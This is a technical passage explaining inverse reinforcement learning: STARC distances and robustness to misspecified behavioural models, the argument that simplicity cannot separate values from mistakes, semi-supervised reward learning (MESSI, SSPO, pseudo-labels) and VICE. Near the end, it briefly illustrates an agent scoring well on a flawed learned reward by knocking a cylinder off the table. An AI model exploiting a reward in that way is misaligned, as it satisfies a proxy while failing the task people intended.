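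Comparing rewards number by number is a poor way to measure such an error. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers greatly without changing any decisions. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same action are almost equal, but they lead to opposite choices. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead uses a *STARC distance* (for "standardised reward comparison"). This is the same 0-to-1 distance used in the earlier results on changed environments, and it takes three steps to compute.

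The first step removes differences that can't affect how the reward ranks policies in the given environment. Potential shaping and S′-redistribution turn a reward R into a whole family of equivalent rewards, and the standardised version c(R) is the member of the family with the smallest Euclidean length. The second step divides c(R) by its length to give s(R), which removes differences of scale. (If c(R) is zero, it stays zero.) The third step takes half the straight-line distance between the results:

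d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

Suppose that in the warehouse the next job is equally likely to be solvent or parcels, whatever the worker does. Shaping can then add any constant to the rewards for both actions in a job, and the version with the smallest norm centres those rewards on zero. The true reward becomes +1 and −1 for the solvent and +1.5 and −1.5 for the parcels. The learned reward becomes +2 and −2 for the solvent and +0.75 and −0.75 for the parcels. As vectors, the two sets of rewards are about 36° apart, which gives a STARC distance of 0.31.

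Identical rankings of policies give a distance of 0, and opposite rankings give 1. By Skalse and Abate's formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° between rewards, which is still a large error, and orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart. Their paper nevertheless describes 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards. A reward that gives every policy the same value is also at distance 0.5 from any reward that doesn't.

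The distance d is useful because it bounds worst-case regret from above and below. When an agent switches to a policy that scores at least as high under the learned reward, it may still lose true return. The largest possible loss, as a fraction of the difference in true return between the best and worst policies, is between L·d and U·d, where L and U are positive constants for the environment. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if d is small. Skalse and Abate prove that any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

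In the warehouse, the largest such loss is 45%. One policy always gets the parcels right and gets the solvent right 62.5% of the time. Another always gets the solvent right and the parcels wrong. Both score 4 under the learned reward (4 × 0.625 + 1.5 for the first policy), but their true scores are 4.25 and 2. The difference of 2.25 is 45% of the full range, which runs from 0 to 5. An agent that found the best policy under the learned reward would lose nothing, so the distance reflects the risk from partial optimisation and forced compromises as well as from the final optimum.

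### When a false model is harmless

With this distance, Skalse and Abate can define when a learner may safely use a false model. Let f be the learner's behavioural model and g the process that really turns a person's reward into behaviour. The learner sees the policy g(R*) and settles on some reward R that explains it, so that f(R) = g(R*). The model f is *ε-robust to misspecification* with g if it meets four conditions:

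1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce.
4. f and g are not the same.

The first condition matters most. It requires that, whatever the person's true reward R₂ is, every reward R₁ that the learner might infer from their behaviour lies within ε of R₂.

The second condition requires the model f to identify the reward accurately enough when f is true. This excludes models that are safe only by coincidence. Suppose f predicts the same policy for two very different rewards, so it can't distinguish them. The first condition could still hold if real people, whose behaviour g describes, never followed that policy.

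The third condition ensures that the learner can find an explanation. If a model assumes that people never choose at random, no reward in it explains a person who does, and what a program infers from that person depends on the program's details. The fourth condition is needed only because a correct model isn't misspecified.

The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) used a stricter, all-or-nothing criterion. It requires the learned reward to have exactly the same best policies as the true one, or to rank all policies in exactly the same order, rather than to be within a distance of ε. Both criteria assume unlimited data and a worst case, so a model fails if even one pair of rewards is badly matched.

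### What each standard model tolerates

The all-or-nothing version gives the clearest comparison of the three standard models. It assumes that the learner knows the right dynamics and discount factor.

| Learner's model | Deviations that preserve the best policies | Deviations that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
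| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong α, and others that are hard to describe simply | Only a wrong α |

The Boltzmann model therefore works under much weaker assumptions than its formula suggests. A Boltzmann learner will find the right policy for that environment as long as the best action in every state is the one the worker is most likely to take, even if the worker's β differs from state to state or the mistakes follow some other pattern. To rank all policies correctly, the learner needs the worker's β to be the same in every state, though it can assume the wrong value for that β. In the warehouse example, the best action is always the most likely one but β is not the same in every state, so the learner will find the right policy but may not rank all policies correctly.

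The optimality model tolerates no wrong assumptions about the person, because it uses only the set of actions that the person takes in each state and treats exactly those actions as best. If the person's mistakes change that set, the learner infers different best actions. The Boltzmann model also uses how often the person takes each action. Some of that information, such as the overall scale, doesn't affect the ranking of policies, so an error in it does no harm.

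Even noisy optimality can fall outside what the Boltzmann model tolerates. Suppose a left turn leads to one route worth 1 and a right turn leads to two routes worth 0.5 each. A driver who follows the maximum causal entropy model with α = 1 and no discounting gives the right turn a soft value of ln(2e^0.5), or about 1.19, because it leads to more routes, and so turns right 55% of the time. A Boltzmann learner infers that turning right is better, and an agent that then turns right gets 0.5 instead of 1. Alice's procrastination also falls outside what the model tolerates, since she chooses the worse action on eight days out of nine.

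For errors of limited size, a Boltzmann learner is ε-robust to a person if and only if the person always acts like a Boltzmann chooser whose reward is at most ε away from the person's own. The same holds for maximum causal entropy. In the warehouse, the worker acts exactly like someone with a β of 1 and gaps of 4 and 1.5. If β is always four times as high in one job as in the other, the inferred reward is never more than 0.32 away from the true one, whatever the true gaps are. In that simple environment, a limit on how much the worker's care varies also limits the error in the reward.

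### Small errors in the discount factor, the dynamics or the policy

Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that a learner whose discount factor or dynamics are slightly wrong cannot be sure of finding exactly the best policies. They supposed, but did not prove, that small errors would still lead to similar policies. The 2024 paper proved that this is not guaranteed. If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, none of the three standard models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, except in an environment where actions have no effect on what happens next. The same limit applies if the learner is wrong about the dynamics of even a single action in a single state.

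One of their examples concerns the discount factor. A person can finish a task directly, for a reward of 0, or pass through an intermediate state and then finish for a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the longer route is worth 0.95. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.94 can explain the person's choices with a reward of 188.95 for entering the intermediate state and −200 for leaving it, since 188.95 − 0.94 × 200 = 0.95. But with the person's real discount factor, this reward makes the longer route worth 188.95 − 0.95 × 200 = −1.05, so an agent that uses it would finish directly.

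An agent that keeps the discount factor of 0.94 would still take the longer way in this case. But the theorem also applies to such an agent, because the true reward could itself have large offsetting parts. As with a change of discount factor after learning, two possible true rewards that produce the same behaviour under the person's factor can be close to 1 apart under the learner's factor. The learner gets the same data in both cases and gives the same answer, which must be at least about 0.5 from one of the two rewards.

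Skalse and Abate illustrate a wrong assumption about the dynamics with a person on a slippery grid, where choosing "right" moves them right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1, and if moves to the left get the matching negative values, they produce identical behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid without slipping, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left. A learner that assumes the grid isn't slippery can't determine which of the two it should infer.

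Small errors in the observed policy can be just as serious, and they are unavoidable because a learner has to estimate the policy from a limited sample. Suppose a person with β = 1 chooses the first of two actions 50.5% of the time, which means they value it 0.02 more than the second. A learner that estimates 49.5% infers the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, can guarantee a distance below 1 against arbitrarily small changes in the policy.

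This last theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the person in the example is almost indifferent and a wrong choice makes them only slightly worse off. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that rewards this close to zero may be unlikely. But requiring the rewards to have a minimum size doesn't restore the guarantee, because a large reward can still consist almost entirely of shaping, which has no effect on behaviour.

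The results on discounting and dynamics also depend on extreme cases. In the discounting example, the reward for leaving the intermediate state had to be below −95 to reverse the decision, when the true reward was 1. A learner that prefers small rewards would not have chosen such a reward, though that preference is also an assumption the data can't confirm. The theorems also don't show how often real programs make large errors. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who used many models from behavioural psychology and found that false models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the error shrinks as the model improves.

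### Whether simplicity can separate wants from mistakes

If a fixed model is always false, the learner could try to infer the model and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it can't do this from behaviour alone, even if it favours simple explanations. They describe a person as a reward R and a *planner* p. The planner is everything that turns wants into actions, including skill, habits and biases, so the person's policy is π = p(R).

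Their argument assumes that observing a person can reveal at most the person's policy, π. Watching the person in more environments teaches the learner more about π, but it never reveals the planner p or the reward function R separately. This ambiguity is harder to resolve than the one that demonstrations from two environments can settle, because that method requires knowing the planner.

Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. A driver who turns left 73% of the time may have a reward that is 1 higher for the left road than for the right, and a β of 1. The same driver may instead have a reward that is 1 higher for the right road and a β of −1, which describes somebody who tends to choose the worse option. Any reward is compatible with the policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

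The next premise is that simplicity doesn't favour the true pair. Suppose that the simplicity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. Given a program for π, a few extra lines are enough to write any of these explanations:

- The person is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever π does.
- The person is perfectly perverse, always does what they want least, and wants to avoid whatever π does.
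- The person wants nothing and follows π automatically.

The three absurd explanations are within a few lines of the shortest one possible. Any pair that produces π, including the true one, contains all the information needed to compute π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The true explanation has to describe both a person's wants and their biases, and could well be longer. Even if it isn't, reversing the sign of the true reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of its reward gives the same π and adds only a few characters.

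Choosing the wrong pair can lead to very high regret. If the learner can't tell R from −R, any policy it recommends has a regret of (best return − its return) under R and (its return − worst return) under −R, with all returns measured under R. The two regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst returns, so at least one of them is half that difference or more. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions*, which link behaviour to values and can't be deduced from observations alone.

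*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later essay by one of the paper's authors, argues that two accounts of a person can make the same predictions about everything the person will ever do and still differ on what would be good for them. An agent that acts on the person's behalf has to choose between the accounts, whereas physical theories that make exactly the same predictions are interchangeable in practice.

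Steinhardt and Evans give the realistic example of Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in many imagined situations. Most people would still not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments, and they would base that judgement on knowledge about addiction that isn't contained in his choices.

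A stronger reply is that the "few extra lines" depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in description of human psychology, the true explanation might be the shortest by a wide margin. This is a fair objection to any claim that simplicity can never help. But whoever designs that language has to build in one account of human error, which is the normative assumption that the argument holds to be necessary.

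The learner can also use different data for the planner and the reward. Researchers could give people tasks with known goals, learn a planner that captures their mistakes, and use it to interpret behaviour whose goal is unknown. This avoids the argument but assumes that people pursued the goals they were given and that they make the same kinds of mistakes elsewhere. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tested learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

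Steinhardt and Evans mention that one could also assume people's choices tend to be closer to their values when they have spent more time on them, consulted experts or tried out the options. Under this assumption, Bob's considered decision about smoking would count for more than his daily habit. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is compatible with all such assumptions. It rules out only replacing them with a preference for simple explanations. The argument doesn't apply in full to most IRL programs because they fix the planner in advance, but doing so exposes them to the errors that Skalse and Abate describe.

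### Assuming less about the demonstrator

Some methods replace a precise model of the person with a weaker assumption. The mildest is that the demonstrator's regret is at most a small ε, with no claim about how their mistakes arise. This is enough to bound the regret of an agent that only imitates. Suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, and that the agent's expected discounted feature totals are within δ of the demonstrator's. The agent's return then differs from the demonstrator's by at most δ, so its regret is at most ε + δ. For example, if the demonstrator falls short of the best return by 0.05 and the agent matches the feature totals to within 0.02, the agent's regret is at most 0.07.

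Allowing for a small regret is harmless for imitation, but this bound does not extend to an agent that infers a reward and optimises it. In the three-state example, going right in B reaches the goal for a reward of 1, waiting there is worth nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. A demonstrator always goes right. If the learner allows for a regret of up to 0.05, it must accept a reward of 0.105 for each step of waiting, because waiting forever would then be worth 1.05 and going right would still be worth 1. An agent that optimises this reward never reaches the goal and loses the entire true return of 1.

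An algorithm can also infer a reward function from a person who is still learning a task. Beginners make many mistakes, and an algorithm that assumes their behaviour is nearly optimal will infer that they want some of the results. If it assumes instead that they are improving, it can infer what they want from how their behaviour changes. A beginner who drops three plates in ten in the first week and one in ten in the second is probably trying not to drop them.

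Jacq, Geist and colleagues developed this idea in *Learning from a Learner* (2019), using a specific rule for improvement. At each stage the person works out the value Qₖ(s, a) of each action, assuming they will follow their current policy πₖ afterwards, and then adopts a new policy with probabilities proportional to exp(Qₖ(s, a) / α). An observer who sees the new policy can calculate α log πₖ₊₁(a | s), which equals Qₖ(s, a) minus a number that depends only on the state. Since the observer also knows πₖ, they can recover the reward from these values, up to potential shaping. Neither policy has to be optimal, and an agent that optimises the inferred reward can do better than the person it watched.

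The method depends on its assumed rule for how the learner improves as much as ordinary IRL depends on a model of finished behaviour. The observer must also know the dynamics and the discount factor, and see the policy at two successive stages. If a beginner improves at one part of the job first only because someone taught it first, the observer may conclude that this part matters most.

Restricting the possible rewards can also make a false model safe. Skalse and Abate give the example of a reward that is non-zero for only one transition. A learner restricted to such rewards can use the wrong discount factor and still find the optimal policies, because with only one reward there is never a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it, and someone who wants a job done both quickly and safely is already trading off two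 goals.

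## Using unlabelled behaviour to fill the gaps

Recordings of behaviour are often plentiful even when labels are scarce. A company training a self-driving car may have a few drives by an instructor it trusts and thousands by motorists whom nobody has assessed. Several methods use unlabelled recordings like these to help choose among the many reward functions that fit the labelled ones.

### Two assumptions about unlabelled behaviour

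An unlabelled drive shows what a motorist did but not whether it was good, so the learner needs an extra assumption to infer anything about the reward from it. The *smoothness assumption* is that similar behaviour deserves similar reward. If a motorist's drive closely resembles the instructor's, the learner should score the two about equally. The *cluster assumption* is that good and bad behaviour form separate groups. If the recorded drives fall into two groups and the instructor's drives all lie in one of them, the learner should place the boundary between good and bad driving between the two groups.

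Behaviour can violate both assumptions. Kang, He and colleagues (2023) describe a "similarity trap" in *STRAPPER*. In one clip, a car drives straight and well. A second clip is almost identical, except that at one step the car fails to avoid a pedestrian. In a third, the car weaves but avoids everyone. People prefer the first clip to the third and the third to the second. A learner that has to give the first two clips nearly the same reward can't reproduce both judgements with any confidence. Smoothness works well in image recognition because small changes to a photograph rarely change what it shows, but a single action can change how people judge a whole drive.

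### Why the clusters break down

Valko, Ghavamzadeh and Lazaric (2012), in *Semi-Supervised Apprenticeship Learning*, used the cluster assumption to extend a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng. In that method, the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w, and the vector μ holds a policy's expected discounted feature totals. The method finds the weights for which the expert outscores every policy generated so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the generated policies and repeats until the margin is close to zero. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, finds the weights by the same calculation if the expert is labelled +1 and every generated policy is labelled −1.

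Valko and colleagues add a penalty for each unlabelled trajectory:

max(1 − |w·μ|, 0)

A trajectory that scores 0.2 or −0.2 receives a penalty of 0.8, while one that scores 1.5 or −1.5 receives no penalty. The penalty is the same on both sides of the boundary and is large only near it. Minimising the penalty therefore pushes the boundary away from dense groups of trajectories and into the gaps between them.

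The method is meant to generate policies like the expert's, yet it labels every policy it generates as bad. Suppose careful motorists stay about 2 seconds behind the car in front and careless ones about half a second. The first generated policy keeps a distance of 0.5 seconds, and a boundary at 1.2 seconds separates it from the expert. A few rounds later, the program generates a policy that keeps 1.95 seconds, against the expert's 2, and labels it −1 as well. The boundary now has to run through the middle of the careful motorists, so the labels no longer match the clusters in the recordings.

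In one of Valko and colleagues' simulations, an agent crossed a grid with the help of ten unlabelled trajectories, half from the expert's policy and half from a policy with a different reward. In the early rounds, the method found a policy that scored better than the expert's demonstrations. After the fifth round, its performance dropped because the growing list of "bad" policies outweighed the unlabelled data. With more rounds, its performance approaches that of the original method. The original method stops when a policy is close enough to the expert's, so its stopping rule can't be used to identify a better one. Valko and colleagues say that the method needs a different rule but don't supply one.

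### MESSI: similar trajectories, similar rewards

Three years later, the same researchers and a new co-author replaced the clusters with a smoothness penalty. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues describe the method, MESSI, in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015, posted online again in 2026). Positive–unlabelled learning treats unlabelled data as a mixture of successes and failures, but MESSI doesn't sort trajectories into classes. An unlabelled trajectory may come from the expert, someone almost as good or someone with other aims.

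MESSI starts from the maximum-entropy model of the demonstrator. Let f(ζ) be the vector of feature totals along a trajectory ζ and θ the vector of reward weights, so that the total reward is θ·f(ζ). With l expert trajectories, the log-likelihood of the weights is

L(θ) = Σ [θ·f(ζᵢ) − log Z(θ)]

where the sum runs over the expert trajectories and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all possible trajectories.

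The u unlabelled trajectories come in through a penalty on pairs:

R(θ) = 1/(2(l + u)) × Σ s(ζ, ζ′) (θ·f(ζ) − θ·f(ζ′))²

Here the sum runs over all pairs of trajectories, expert and unlabelled, and s(ζ, ζ′) measures how similar the two are. The penalty is large when the reward gives very different totals to similar trajectories. A common choice of similarity is exp(−‖f(ζ) − f(ζ′)‖² / 2σ), which is 1 for identical feature totals and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. MESSI then looks for the weights that maximise

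L(θ) − λR(θ)

where λ sets how much smoothness counts against fitting the expert.

To climb this objective, the program needs its gradient. The derivative of θ·f(ζᵢ) is f(ζᵢ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the average of f over all trajectories, weighted by their probabilities under the current reward. Call this average f̄(θ), and call the expert's average feature totals f*. The likelihood then contributes l(f* − f̄(θ)). In the penalty, write d for f(ζ) − f(ζ′). Each squared term (θ·d)² has the derivative 2(θ·d)d, and the 2 cancels the one in front of the sum. The whole gradient is

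l(f* − f̄(θ)) − λ/(l + u) × Σ s(ζ, ζ′) (θ·d) d

The update rule printed in the paper instead adds a positive multiple of Σ s(ζ, ζ′)(θ·d)², which is a single number and can't be added to a vector of weights. The plus sign would also make the penalty grow. This is probably a misprint, since the workshop version, *MESSI* (2014), uses a gradient step on the combined objective.

Suppose the reward has two features, the share of time in the left lanes and collisions, with current weights of 2 and −2. The only expert trajectory stays in the left lanes without a collision, so its feature totals are (1, 0). The only unlabelled driver stays on the right without a collision, so its totals are (0, 0). With σ = 5, their similarity is 0.90, and the correct rule gives a penalty gradient of (1.81, 0). A gradient descent step on the penalty lowers the left-lane weight and leaves the collision weight unchanged,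 which is right if the expert was on the left by chance.

If the unlabelled driver instead stays on the left and crashes, the totals are (1, 1) and the gradient is (0, −1.81). The same rule moves the collision weight from −2 towards zero, so the learned reward subtracts less for a crash. The penalty shrinks the reward difference between two trajectories regardless of which is better, so whether it helps depends on how the unlabelled drivers differ from one another and from the expert.

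The full algorithm starts with random weights and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the policy that the maximum-entropy model predicts for the current weights.
2. Work out how often this policy visits each state, and from that its expected feature totals f̄(θ).
3. Move the weights along the gradient.
4. If the largest weight exceeds a fixed limit in size, scale all the weights down until it equals the limit.

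Without the last step, an expert who always seeks one feature and always avoids another would drive the two weights towards plus and minus infinity. The limit also controls how strongly the expert's behaviour influences the policy. With a very low limit, all trajectories have similar rewards and the policy stays close to random.

### The highway experiment

Audiffren and colleagues tested MESSI on a simulated four-lane highway, where a car can move left, move right or stay in its lane. The reward has four features: collisions, driving off the road, being in the two left lanes and being in the two right lanes. The true reward heavily penalises collisions and leaving the road but doesn't favour any lane. The learner received 20 unlabelled trajectories and one expert trajectory, which avoided both hazards but stayed on the left throughout. The researchers scored each learned policy by its expected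 number of collisions and departures from the road, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

They varied the source of the unlabelled trajectories. Some came from the expert's distribution, meaning the behaviour that the maximum-entropy model predicts under the true reward. Others came from drivers with either a weaker penalty for both hazards or no penalty for collisions.

| Source of the unlabelled trajectories | MESSI compared with maximum-entropy IRL on the expert trajectory alone |
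|---|---|
| All from the expert's distribution | Better, by the widest margin |
| At least about 15% from the expert's distribution, the rest from one of the other groups | Better |
| None from the expert's distribution | Worse, and worse still with more trajectories |

The 15% requirement amounts to only three trajectories in a set of 20. The gradient suggests why so few are enough. A learner that sees only the expert's drive may infer that the left lanes matter. Unlabelled drivers who use both sides of the road without crashing weaken that inference, as in the two-feature example. When every unlabelled driver is careless, collisions account for more of the variation between trajectories, and the penalty reduces the collision weight, which is the most important one to keep.

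The result here probably depended mostly on the choice of unlabelled data and little on the similarity measure. Audiffren and colleagues scale the features so that each total lies between 0 and 1. With four features and σ = 5, even the two most different trajectories possible then have a similarity of 0.67, so the penalty treats all pairs as fairly similar.

A well-chosen similarity measure can make unlabelled behaviour more useful. In another of their tests, an agent has to walk around a pit, and the expert always goes round it in the same direction. The researchers knew that a good path turns exactly once, so they defined two paths as similar if they had about the same number of turns. MESSI's advantage was larger than in the highway test, but the researchers had supplied much of the missing knowledge themselves through this definition.

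If λ is too small, MESSI behaves like the ordinary method, and if it is too large, the reward becomes so smooth that it no longer separates good driving from bad. On the simulated highway, the researchers could check their results against the true reward. But a company with thousands of unassessed drives doesn't know whether 15% of them resemble its instructor's or none do, and those two cases call for opposite decisions about using the data.

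### Early errors that grow

A more direct approach is to have the learner weight the unlabelled trajectories itself. Audiffren and colleagues built a baseline that does this by *expectation–maximisation*, a general method for data with missing labels. It starts from an arbitrary reward and alternates two steps. The expectation step weights every trajectory by its probability under the current reward. The maximisation step fits a new reward to the weighted trajectories, as if they were all demonstrations.

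An error in the first reward can then reinforce itself. Suppose drivers can only tailgate or keep their distance. The expert, who is the only labelled driver, and 8 unlabelled drivers keep their distance, while 12 unlabelled drivers tailgate. The learner starts with equal rewards for both behaviours, so it weights all 21 trajectories equally and fits a reward under which 57% of drivers tailgate. In the next round, each tailgater gets more weight, and the predicted share rises to 64%. Each further round multiplies the odds of tailgating by 12/9, so after ten rounds the learned reward predicts that 95% of drivers tailgate.

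On the highway, the baseline beat MESSI for a few iterations and did worse in all the others. A user couldn't know to stop it during those few iterations without scoring the policy with the true reward. Audiffren and colleagues point out that MESSI's performance rises steadily, so a user can stop it at any time. But without the true reward, the user also can't tell whether MESSI has settled on a better or worse result than ignoring the unlabelled data would give.

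In a longer technical report, Audiffren and colleagues also tried the simplest option, treating every unlabelled trajectory as an expert demonstration. This hurt performance even when half of the trajectories came from the expert's distribution.

### Pseudo-labels for preferences

When people have labelled only a few comparisons, a reward model trained on them can score the rest of the data to produce *pseudo-labels*, which stand in for human judgements in further training. *SURF* (2022) applied this to pairs of clips of agent behaviour, and *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) to pairs of answers from language models. Both methods keep a pseudo-label only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold.

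Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, go further and label answers that aren't paired with an alternative. Such answers are abundant because developers already use collections of them to train models by imitation. The method, SSPO, scores an answer by the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to it, multiplied by a constant. Training on human comparisons raises the scores of preferred answers ("winners") relative to rejected ones ("losers").

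SSPO then estimates how the scores of known winners and known losers are distributed, and picks the threshold δ that minimises the chance of a wrong label:

P(winner) × P(score < δ | winner) + P(loser) × P(score > δ | loser)

An unpaired answer becomes a pseudo-winner if it scores above the threshold and a pseudo-loser if it scores below. Suppose winners and losers are equally common, and winners score 1 on average while losers score 0. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best threshold is 0.5, and it mislabels 16% of each group.

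Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some threshold separates all the winners from all the losers in the labelled data with high probability. These conditions are demanding. For the 611 comparisons in their smallest main experiment, a 95% guarantee requires the average scores of winners and losers to be about 9 standard deviations apart, compared with 2 in the example above. The theorem is therefore a version of the cluster assumption, applied to scores instead of trajectories. The theorem also covers only the labelled answers, and the unpaired ones come from a different dataset. Lee and colleagues present it as a conceptual foundation for models that have already learned to tell the two groups apart.

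The main experiment used Mistral 7B, a language model from 2023, with 1% or 10% of a dataset of about 61,000 comparisons and 20,786 unpaired answers. The scores below are win rates against a reference model, judged by another language model and corrected for answer length. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the comparisons alone. SPA generates new answers and labels them itself.

| Method | Use of extra data | 1% of comparisons | 10% of comparisons |
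|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| SPA | Labels its own new answers | 18.2% | 19.1% |
| DPO plus imitation | Copies every unpaired answer | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| SSPO | Sorts unpaired answers into winners and losers | 26.7% | 30.0% |

SSPO trained on 611 comparisons beats SPA trained on ten times as many. But in an appendix, Lee and colleagues report that imitation, which treats every unpaired answer as a good example, yields 9.5 of the 9.7 points that SSPO gains over DPO. The unpaired answers were evidently worth copying, and sorting them into good and bad added little. On Llama 3 8B with 1% of the comparisons, SSPO scored 14.8%, about the same as an older pseudo-labelling method at 14.9%, though it clearly beat that method with 10%.

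### When a model confirms its own mistakes

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that an image classifier trained on its own predictions (pseudo-labels) overfits to the wrong ones, which they call *confirmation bias*. People use pseudo-labels because labels are scarce, but *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that confirmation bias gets worse as labels become scarcer, and that the accuracy of the earliest pseudo-labels matters most.

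Suppose that in 600 comparisons the better answer was also the longer one. The reward model learns to favour length, labels long unpaired answers as winners and trains on them, which strengthens this bias. A confidence threshold doesn't help, because the model is most confident about the longest answers. Kang and colleagues describe the opposite failure for clips of behaviour. A partly trained reward model scores two nearly identical clips as a tie, even though one contains a fatal step, and the next model is trained on that tie.

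SSPO's defence is to train almost entirely on human comparisons at first, so that the model learns from reliable labels before it relies on its own. The weight of the human comparisons then declines towards a floor equal to their share of the data, which is 2.9% in the experiment with 611 comparisons. Arazo and colleagues found that including a minimum number of real labels in every training batch also helps. Neither measure corrects a mistake if there are too few real labels to reveal it.

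Pseudo-labels can also be wrong because a comparison fixes only the difference between two answers' scores, not their level. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the answers to one question score 101 and 100, and the answers to another score 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 50 labels both answers to the first question as winners and both answers to the second as losers.

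To correct this, they push the average score of each labelled pair towards zero during training. They tested the method on reward models tailored to individual users, with 50 to 150 comparisons per user. Adding pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points without the correction and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it. In a separate test with deliberately noisy labels, the benefit fell from 3.2 points to 0.7 when all the unlabelled answers came from language models that had produced none of the labelled ones. Like MESSI, the method helps most when the unlabelled data resemble the labelled data.

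Recent work trains reasoning models without human labels. A model answers the same problem many times, and each answer that agrees with the majority earns a reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), this at first worked about as well as training on correct answers for some sets of mathematics problems, but longer training could make performance collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports failures under prolonged training in every model tested except one that specialises in mathematics. As with expectation–maximisation on the highway, the model passes through a good stage that can't be identified from its own reward. Here, however, the researchers could tell when to stop by using a small set of problems with known answers that they had kept out of training.

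## High scores in states nobody labelled

A program that learns a reward from success examples also needs examples of failure, which it usually takes from the agent's own behaviour. If it uses only unskilled early behaviour, a later policy can reach states that the reward model wrongly scores as successes. If it keeps adding new behaviour and labels all of it as failure, it eventually penalises the agent for completing the task correctly.

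### Learning from examples of the finished job

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) presents VICE, a method that learns a reward from desired outcomes alone. To get a robot to push a cylinder to a target, a person supplies only pictures of the cylinder at the target.

VICE replaces the reward with the logarithm of the probability of an *event*, here that the cylinder is at the target. A neural network estimates this probability, p(s, a), for each action a in state s. The reward is 0 if the event is certain and about −2.3 if its probability is 10%. The agent never has to observe whether the event happened, which is useful because a real robot rarely gets such confirmation.

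The user also chooses when the event should happen. In a task such as balancing, it should happen at every step. The probability of that is the product of the probabilities at each step, and its logarithm is the sum of the rewards, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. In a task such as pushing a cylinder, the event only has to happen once. If its probabilities at the T steps of an episode are p₁ to p_T, the probability that it happens at least once is

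1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T)

If the event has a 50% chance of happening at each of two steps, it has a 25% chance of happening at both and a 75% chance of happening at least once. A third option requires the event to happen at one specified step.

The "at least once" formula can add up small errors. If an agent spends 100 steps in states that the network rates as 1% likely to be successes, its estimated chance of having succeeded is 63%, even if it never touched the cylinder.

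Given the success examples, VICE repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train a classifier, the *discriminator*, to tell the success examples from the recorded behaviour.
3. Improve the policy using the event probabilities that the discriminator has learned.

The discriminator has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a | s))

Here π is the current policy. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p(s, a) − log π(a | s). The first term is the reward for the event, and the second is an entropy bonus.

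A simpler method trains a classifier once to separate the success examples from states that a random policy reaches, then uses it as the reward. A robot arm that moves at random hardly ever touches the cylinder, so the classifier could reach perfect accuracy by checking only whether the cylinder has moved. An agent optimising this reward could score as well by knocking the cylinder off the table as by moving it to the target. VICE would add pictures of the cylinder on the floor to the negative examples in the next round, which would lower their score.

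Fu and colleagues compared the two methods on three simulated tasks. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five trials, using the "at least once" version.

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | Reward for being in the goal region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point through a maze | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Walk a four-legged "ant" to a goal | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
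| Push a cylinder to a target | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The ant started 3 metres from its goal and, with the fixed classifier, ended up further away on average. VICE also did better than training on the true success signal on the two harder tasks. That signal is zero until the agent reaches the goal region, whereas the learned probability can rise as the agent gets closer.

### When success counts as failure

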